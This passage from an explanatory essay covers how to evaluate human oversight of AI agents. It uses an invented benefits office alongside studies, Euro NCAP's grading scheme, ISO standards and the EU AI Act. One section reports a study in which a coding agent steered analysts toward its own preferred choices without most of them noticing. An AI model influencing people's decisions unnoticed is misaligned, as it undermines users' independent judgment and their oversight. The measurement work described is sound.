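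Interruptions alone don't show whether users are supervising an agent better, because the share of mistakes they catch also depends on how many the agent makes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 turns. Users interrupt 50 turns, and 30 of those interruptions catch a mistake. A year later, they interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns and catch 63 mistakes. If the agent still makes 100 mistakes, users now catch 63% of them instead of 30%, so supervision has improved. If the agent now makes 210 mistakes, users still catch 30%, and the system has got worse.

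The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by checking a random sample of the turns that nobody interrupted. About 4% of those turns would contain a mistake in the first case, and about 16% in the second.

Other explanations need other data:

| Possible reason for more interruptions | How to check |
|---|---|
| Users take on harder tasks | Compare interruption rates on tasks of similar difficulty |
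| Users interrupt instead of refusing permission | Add refused permissions to interruptions and see whether the total has changed |
| Users who rarely interrupt have stopped using the agent | Follow the same people over time |
| The agent has become slower | Sort interruptions by reason and look at waiting times |

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the old default pushed new users toward approving each action. The default changed in August, so auto-approval rates from before and after the change are not comparable. A later rise might mean only that people kept the new setting.

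### What usage logs miss

Logs record that a person accepted something, but not whether they thought about it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 data analysts work with a coding agent on a policy question. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. Participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Asking people whether they made up their own minds won't provide the information missing from the logs, because many don't notice how much the agent influenced them.

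High acceptance can also accompany lower quality. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 65.0% of agent-written code survived when agents wrote virtually all of the final version, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. But according to an automated scanner, the code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but an evaluator who judged quality by survival rate would have missed the difference in security flaws.

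Logs don't show what happened after a session ended. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model read each session and judge how well the user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. It counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
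| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

The figures account for task type, task value, the month and whether the user worked in software. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the link. The study also couldn't establish whether anyone later used the work.

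The gap is still large enough to justify recording who is using a system. If the benefits office hired many new clerks, its success rate could fall with no change in the agent. Growth can also push a measure up. The share of agent-written code that survived in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September's, but the number of projects had more than tripled and the mix of agents had changed, so some of the improvement may have come from these changes.

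### The missing baseline

Once a workflow is running, an organization sees only the joint results of people and AI. It can't tell whether the workflow is still worth keeping, because it no longer sees what either would have done alone.

The benefits office avoids this problem as long as it saves every draft and clerks record their own decisions before reading the draft, but a busy office will be tempted to let them start from the draft.

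Khosravi and Huo, whose clinical reanalysis found that AI-assisted doctors did worse than the AI alone, propose recovering the human-only and agent-only baselines by replaying some of the tasks. In a human-only replay, someone does the task again without the AI, and in an agent-only replay, the agent does it without human help. Doing both for every task would be too expensive, so the computer selects tasks at random, with a known probability for each task and each kind of replay.

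The tasks to replay must be chosen at random. If managers replayed only the claims that looked suspicious, they would not learn how clerks perform on the rest. Every task must have some chance of selection, and the evaluator must set the selection probabilities before seeing any replay results.

The method fills in the remaining tasks with predictions. In a small pilot, the evaluator runs every task all three ways and uses the results to predict the baseline from information in the logs, such as the type of claim. Each later task then gets a score for the workflow's gain over that baseline:

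score if not replayed = workflow's result − predicted baseline

score if replayed = workflow's result − predicted baseline − (actual baseline − predicted baseline) / replay probability

Suppose a clerk with the agent decides a claim correctly, which scores 1. The predicted baseline is 0.8, meaning a clerk alone would have an 80% chance of being right. The claim has a 0.2 probability of replay. In fact, a clerk alone would have got it wrong, so the actual baseline is 0 and the true gain is 1.

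- Without a replay, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is too low because the prediction was too generous.
- With a replay, the score is 1 − 0.8 − (0 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 4.2. This is far too high for a single claim, but it makes up for the four in five similar claims that nobody replays.
- On average, the score is 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, the true gain.

The average is correct no matter how poor the prediction is. If the prediction had been 0.3, the two scores would have been 2.2 and 0.7, which also average 1. But these scores are closer together, so with a better prediction the evaluator needs fewer tasks for the same precision. The evaluator averages the scores over all tasks and calculates a lower bound for each gain, as in a test before release.

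### Which tasks to replay

Khosravi and Huo also derive a rule for spending a limited replay budget. Within each comparison, and apart from a minimum and maximum, the replay probability follows a square root:

replay probability ∝ √(expected squared error of the prediction / cost of the replay)

A task that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be chosen. This is close to Neyman allocation, a standard method. The new part is that the rule also shifts budget toward whichever comparison is harder to settle, because its gain is closer to the pass mark or its results are noisier.

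The researchers simulated 3,000 tasks at a time, usually allowing 1,200 replays instead of the 6,000 needed to replay every task both ways. In the first three rows, the workflow was better than both alternatives, so the percentages show how often each method reached the correct verdict.

| Simulated situation | Khosravi and Huo's rule | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder to settle | 77.1% | 65.1% |
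| The same, with human replays costing five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Both comparisons about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Workflow no better than the person (wrong verdicts) | 3.6% | 4.6% |

In the first row, the true gains were 4 points over the person and 16 over the agent, so spending more on human replays helped. In the third, both gains were 4 points, so neither comparison was harder, and errors in the pilot could lead the rule to spend more on the wrong one. With only 1,000 tasks, the rule lost its advantage even when one comparison was harder, and both methods reached the correct verdict about 30% of the time.

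The rule has had less testing on real data. Khosravi and Huo applied it to the X-ray project but shifted the average results, because the original gains were too far from the pass marks for the choice of replays to matter. With a fifth of the full replay budget, the rule's typical error in the harder gain was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. But the gain was only about 0.01, so the estimate was still too rough to support a verdict.

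The benefits office doesn't need the allocation rule, because it doesn't require synergy and its saved drafts already provide the agent's baseline. Each week, a computer could pick one finished claim per clerk, and a different clerk could decide it again without seeing the draft. With 20 clerks, that gives about 1,000 replays a year. Senior officers would have to work out the right answer to each claim, which may cost more than the replays.

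### Effects that take months to appear

Some benefits look large early on and smaller later. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 and gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code. They became more likely than the control group to use AI for tasks such as analysis (42% compared with 35%). After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. A shorter trial that counted new projects would have looked like a success. Papers can take more than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to papers, or they may remain unfinished.

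Some harms also develop slowly. People who rely on an AI system may get worse at doing the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

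People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow or shrink over months of work.

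An AI system can look better because its users have lost skill. If the benefits office's clerks fell from 76% to 70% accuracy when working without the system, while the workflow stayed at 84%, the measured gain would rise from 8 points to 14. The office should therefore compare the clerks' unaided accuracy with what it was before release, as well as with the workflow's accuracy.

Small drops in accuracy are hard to detect. With 400 unaided claims before release and 400 a year later, accuracy would have to fall by about 8 points for the office to have an 80% chance of noticing. The weekly replays would provide more data, but the office would also have to check that the claims hadn't become harder. It could mix in some past claims of known difficulty that the clerks haven't seen, or have a few randomly chosen clerks keep working the old way. If accuracy fell among the clerks who use the agent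 but not among the others, harder claims could not be the reason.

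## Reaching a verdict from several measures

The benefits office has to make one decision based on nine results before release. The table gives the invented figures, several of which the office could calculate only after the main test.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completed without help | At least 380 of 400 | 392 | Pass |
| Average time per draft | At most 4 minutes | 3.8 minutes | Pass |
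| System Usability Scale | At least 70 | 72 | Pass |
| Planted errors found | At least 48 of 60 | 48 | Pass |
| False trust | At most 10% | 12.5% | Fail |
| Corrections made exactly as requested | At least 54 of 60 | 51 | Fail |
| Stop commands that work within 5 seconds | 20 of 20 | 20 | Pass |
| Extra right decisions | At least 16 | 32 | Pass |
| Extra right decisions on hard claims | At least 0 | 4 | Pass |

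Clerks found 80% of the planted errors but missed most of the agent's real ones. In the main test, their final decisions matched 316 right drafts and 45 wrong ones, which gives a false trust rate of 12.5% (45/361). The agent produced only 72 wrong drafts in all, so the clerks let through 45 of its 72 mistakes. The 80% figure therefore overstates how well they check the agent's work.

### Totals, minimum marks and profiles

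A weighted total is the most familiar way to combine results. The office could divide each result by its pass mark, multiply by a weight and add up:

total = Σ wᵢ × (resultᵢ / pass markᵢ)

A system passes if its total is 1 or more. The next table uses one measure for each dimension and gives each measure a weight of a quarter. The last column shows what the results would be if the clerks had found only 18 of the 60 planted errors.

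| Dimension | Actual result | If clerks miss most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 392/380 = 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Transparency | 48/48 = 1.00 | 18/48 = 0.38 |
| Directability | 51/54 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Joint performance | 32/16 = 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 1.24 | 1.09 |

The agent passes either way. It would pass even if the clerks found only 2 of the 60 errors, because the large gain in right decisions makes up for almost any weak result on the other measures. Clerks can make such a gain while checking carelessly. If they had accepted every draft unread, they would have been right on 328 claims, 24 more than they managed alone. But they would also have accepted whatever the agent produced after a bad update.

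The total also depends on how the office counts joint performance, which few readers would notice. If it counts every right decision (336 against a required 320) instead of only the extra ones (32 against a required 16), the score in that row falls from 2.00 to 1.05. The total in the last column then drops to 0.85, and the agent fails.

Weighted totals make sense when a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. An office can add the time its clerks spend to the cost of correcting wrong decisions, because both can be expressed in money. It can't add ease of use and unnoticed errors in the same way, because a pleasant screen doesn't compensate a family for an error that nobody noticed.

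With minimum marks, the agent has to pass on every dimension, so finding only 18 planted errors means failing, whatever the other results. The main drawback is that good systems fail too. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of nine marks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all nine is only 39%. A near miss also counts the same as a very bad result, and a supplier has no reason to do better than the minimum. An evaluator can reduce these problems by setting few minimums and deciding in advance which failures rule a system out and which call for a repair and a new test.

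The remaining option is a profile, which lists the results without combining them. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who audited the standard benchmarks, recommend profiles in place of single scores. They also want every claim tied to the level its evidence comes from: the model, its responses, its interaction with users, or its deployment. For example, the office's trials with unreadable payslips support a claim about what the agent reports, but not about what clerks do with the report.

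A profile suits a publisher whose readers have different needs, because a hospital and a call centre can reasonably choose different systems from the same profile. But a buyer has to say yes or no, and one who sees the profile before choosing a decision rule can find a reason for either answer. The office would do best to set minimum marks for the decision and publish a profile showing how the agent passed or failed.

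### Who should set the marks, and when

The people who bear the consequences of a failure should have a say in setting the pass mark meant to prevent it. In the benefits office, clerks know how slow a screen they can tolerate, the finance team knows what a correction costs, and claimants' representatives know how a wrongful refusal affects a household. The supplier can advise on what is technically feasible but shouldn't have a vote. Nor should a manager who has already promised the agent to a minister.

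Public bodies may need wider approval. The essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's proposal to shift oversight from individuals to institutions. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of AI, then submit it to democratic review. A council committee could decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and several other marks follow from that decision, though it could hardly choose the number of planted errors.

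The office should set the pass marks after a small pilot and before the main test. The pilot shows whether clerks understand the tasks and how much the results vary. The marks shouldn't be based on the agent's pilot results, because a mark based on what the agent can already do will always look achievable. If a mark turns out to be foolish, the office can change it for the next version and publish both the old verdict and the reason for the change.

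Repeated testing can undermine even a sensible pass mark. An agent that truly makes 85% of corrections as requested has about an 18% chance of reaching 54 out of 60 by luck in one test, and about a 46% chance of doing so at least once in three. The office should therefore allow one test per version and require suppliers to change something before they test again.

### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

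Euro NCAP, the organization behind Europe's five-star car safety ratings, also grades systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its scheme limits how far a capable system can make up for an inattentive driver. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points for vehicle assistance, which covers how well the car steers and manages its speed, and up to 100 for driver engagement. Only the lower of the two counts:

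grading score = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

Safety backup, worth another 100 points, covers what happens when a sensor fails, the driver stops responding or a collision is close. A car needs 160 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry".

Driver engagement has four parts worth 25 points each, and they resemble transparency and directability. Consumer information covers whether the name and advertising give an accurate idea of the system. System status covers whether the driver can see what the system is doing. Driver monitoring covers whether the car detects distraction, and driving collaboration covers how it responds when the driver steers.

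Tesla's Autopilot shows the effect of the cap. In Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025), the car scored 96.1 for vehicle assistance and 30.9 for driver engagement. The testers objected to the name, which suggests full automation. The car also scored only 1 out of 25 for driving collaboration because it resisted the driver's steering and then switched the assistance off. Assistance competence, the capped part, was published as 30% and safety backup as 94%, and the car was graded Moderate.

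Euro NCAP tested the car under an earlier protocol, but a total of 124 would earn the same grade under the 2026 thresholds. Averaging assistance and engagement instead of taking the lower score would raise the total to about 158, less than three points short of Very Good. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports that the Porsche Macan earned that grade with a better balance, scoring 85% for assistance competence and 92% for safety backup.

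The cap is only partial, since safety backup can still raise an unbalanced car's grade. According to Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings*, unbalanced cars with good backup end up as Moderate. Under the 2026 protocol, a car with assisted driving must also earn at least half the points for both driver monitoring and driving collaboration, or it gets no driver-monitoring points in its main safety rating. A car that repeated the Model S's 1 out of 25 would miss that minimum.

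The reasoning behind the cap applies well beyond cars, because the more a system does, the less its user has to do and the more easily the user's attention drifts. The benefits office could credit the agent's accuracy only up to the share of errors that clerks catch. This would need care, because 82% accuracy and 80% detection are on different scales, whereas Euro NCAP designed its two scores to be comparable. The office does have the advantage of having watched its users, while Euro NCAP mostly scores features of the car. For example, a system gets 10 points for having a word like "assist" in its name, whether or not drivers then pay more attention.

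### What the standard and the law require

In ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, ISO (2023) defines three properties close to directability and transparency:

- **User controllability** is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner.
- **Intervenability** is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.
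- **Transparency** is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned.

These definitions are useful for checking that a plan hasn't left anything out, which is one of the standard's stated purposes. They don't contain a test or a pass mark, so an evaluator still has to decide whether "timely" means five seconds or five minutes. The definition of transparency is also too weak for evaluating users, because a supplier can meet it by communicating information that nobody understands.

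According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, voting on the draft second edition closed in March 2026, and publication is planned for July 2027. The draft adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services but keeps the wording of all three definitions. A companion specification, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 25058* (2024), covers how to evaluate AI quality, including user controllability and transparency.

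The EU's AI Act legally requires similar properties in high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act probably wouldn't apply to the invented office, which pays its clerks in pounds, but it would apply to a similar office in Dublin. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the organization using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

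Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them along with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI; staff must have adequate AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50, on disclosing and marking AI-generated content, among other things | 2 August 2026 |
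| Articles 13 and 14, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 13 and 14, AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

COBALT, a law firm, points out that the Article 50 duties went ahead despite the delay. They require a different kind of transparency, because knowing that an AI system wrote a text doesn't help a clerk judge whether the text is right.

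Article 14 is fairly specific about what overseers should be able to do, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) sets out. An evaluator can match several of its expectations with a measurement:

| Overseers should be able to | Possible measure | Benefits office's result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output correctly | Planted errors found | 48 of 60 |
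| Stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI | Wrong drafts accepted | 45 of 72 |
| Override the output | Right first decisions kept despite a wrong draft | 20 of 44 |
| Interrupt the system | Stop commands that work within 5 seconds | 20 of 20 |

The Act doesn't specify whether 45 out of 72 is acceptable, or whether anyone has to collect such a count. A supplier might argue that a warning in the manual makes clerks aware of over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on suppliers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

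Some vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, since no single detection rate would suit both. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, and that following them will create a presumption of compliance. According to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development in December 2025. Until a standard sets numbers, buyers have to choose their own.

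### When the AI alone does better

A verdict is hardest to reach when a workflow performs better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The benefits office isn't clearly in this position yet, but a better agent could put it there. If a new version of the agent were right on 376 of the 400 claims, and clerks judged its drafts as they do now, the workflow would be right on only 369.

The argument for removing the clerk is that the seven extra mistakes would affect real claimants and, at £250 each, would cost £1,750 on top of the clerks' time. Combinations of people and AI elsewhere have also done worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A clerk's signature may even do harm by reassuring managers that someone has checked.

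Defenders of human involvement usually begin with accountability. They argue that a claimant who loses an income should be able to reach someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. That is a good reason to have such a person, but a clerk who has merely approved a draft may be unable to do either. The office could ask clerks to justify a sample of decisions without the draft in front of them. It could also compare how often appeals correct wrong decisions made by clerks and by the agent. If appeals work equally well in both cases, accountability is a reason to have people handle appeals rather than every claim. Whether citizens have a right to a human decision regardless of accuracy is a question for legislators that testing can't answer.

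Rare failures are a stronger reason for caution, because an ordinary test can't rule them out. A fault that affects one claim in 5,000 has a 92% chance of not appearing in 400 claims. But keeping a clerk helps only if the clerk would notice. Suppose clerks would catch 60% of such failures, the share who noticed the unopened wage record. The routine losses from keeping them are about £4.38 per claim in extra mistakes and £2 in reading time. To justify that, each rare failure would have to cost about £53,000:

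break-even cost = (4.38 + 2) / (0.6 / 5,000) ≈ £53,000

Few single claims cost that much, but a faulty update can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Suppose an update causes a fault in one claim in 100, and the office decides 1,000 claims a week. If clerks check every claim and catch 60% of the faults, they would find the first one after about 170 claims, or roughly a day's work. If they check only a random one in 20, finding it would take about 3,300 claims, or more than three weeks. The office can compare the harm done in those weeks with the cost of checking every claim. It can test whether 60% is realistic by occasionally planting errors in the normal queue.

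The AI's lead can also depend on a questionable standard of what is right. If the agent's lead came mostly from claims on which the two senior officers disagreed, it would show only that the agent agrees with the officer who resolved those disputes, not that it applies the rules better. Scoring undisputed claims separately would settle this. Goals can also change, so when the benefit rules change, the office should compare the agent and the clerks on the first few hundred claims under the new rules. For work with no agreed standard, such as drafting a speech, the speaker's judgment is part of the goal, so an AI can't show that it does better without that person.

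Some errors also could not show up in the test, because all 400 claims were old, complete and from one office. A clerk may learn from a phone call that a claimant's partner has just moved out, while the agent has only the file. The office could test the clerks and the agent on later claims, claims from other offices and claims with information missing. If the agent kept its lead on all of them, this objection would be much weaker.

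### Synergy as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues offer a way to judge a workflow that doesn't outperform the AI alone. They argue that synergy, which they call "complementarity", is evidence that a workflow is reliable, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. They start from someone outside the workflow, such as a patient or a claimant, who wants to know whether to accept its result. They argue that this person is justified in accepting the result if the process behind it usually gives adequate results for that kind of task.

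They use the example of an AI that never makes a mistake to show that synergy can't be required. No workflow can beat that AI, yet a workflow in which the person always defers to it may be perfectly reliable. Synergy isn't enough either, because a team can beat two poor performers and still be poor. It also can't help with a particular decision, since nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known. A claimant can instead have the workflow's track record.

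Ferrario and colleagues would consider that record alongside other evidence, which they sort into three categories. The first is performance, including results for different groups of people and how well users correct the AI's errors. The second is whether the process meets the standards of its field, for example by predicting the right thing and reporting uncertainty. The third is how the institution handles training, monitoring, responsibility for mistakes and control of updates.

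This is a sensible correction to treating synergy as the only goal. It explains how the benefits office can approve a workflow that may not beat the agent, and why an update weakens the case for approval, since the old results describe a different process. But the account gives no weights for the different kinds of evidence, which is also the weakness of a profile. An institution could use its training records and audit committee to excuse a workflow that demonstrably makes more mistakes than the AI would alone. The example of the perfect AI can also be used against keeping a person, since someone who always defers to it adds cost and no accuracy. Where the AI alone does better, the institution should have to name the benefit it expects from keeping a person and show that it has measured that benefit.

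### The benefits office's verdict

The agent met seven of the nine marks, but the office doesn't release it because the two it missed concern whether clerks can rely on what they approve.

This decision has a price. Each claim decided without the agent costs the office a net £10. At 1,000 claims a week, that is £10,000 a week, and about 80 claimants a week get a wrong decision that the workflow would have avoided. If the faults had been expensive to repair, a limited release might have been the better choice. Here the repairs look small, so the office gives the supplier six weeks and sets these conditions:

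- **Missing records.** The screen must list the records each claim requires and use the system's log to mark those the agent opened. At least 16 of 20 clerks must then notice an unopened one.
- **False trust.** On 400 new claims, at most 10% of accepted drafts may be wrong. The office will also publish the share of wrong drafts that clerks accepted.
- **Corrections.** The agent must recalculate the whole claim after every correction and highlight what changed. It must then make at least 54 of 60 new corrections exactly as requested.
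- **Unfinished drafts.** The agent may not save anything to a claimant's record until a clerk approves it.

The office will also use the new claims to check whether the changes have reduced the gain in right decisions, which must still be at least 16. It will repeat the stop test because the supplier will have changed how the agent saves its work.

If the agent passes, clerks will keep recording their own decisions first for at least a year, to preserve both baselines. The law requires a clerk to decide, and the test gives the office no reason to ask for a change. The agent was 2 points behind the workflow, a difference that could be due to chance. The office will reconsider if a later version clearly beats the workflow on new claims, including the hard ones.

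If the agent fails again, the office will test a second clerk on the hard claims instead, with the same £10 per claim to spend.
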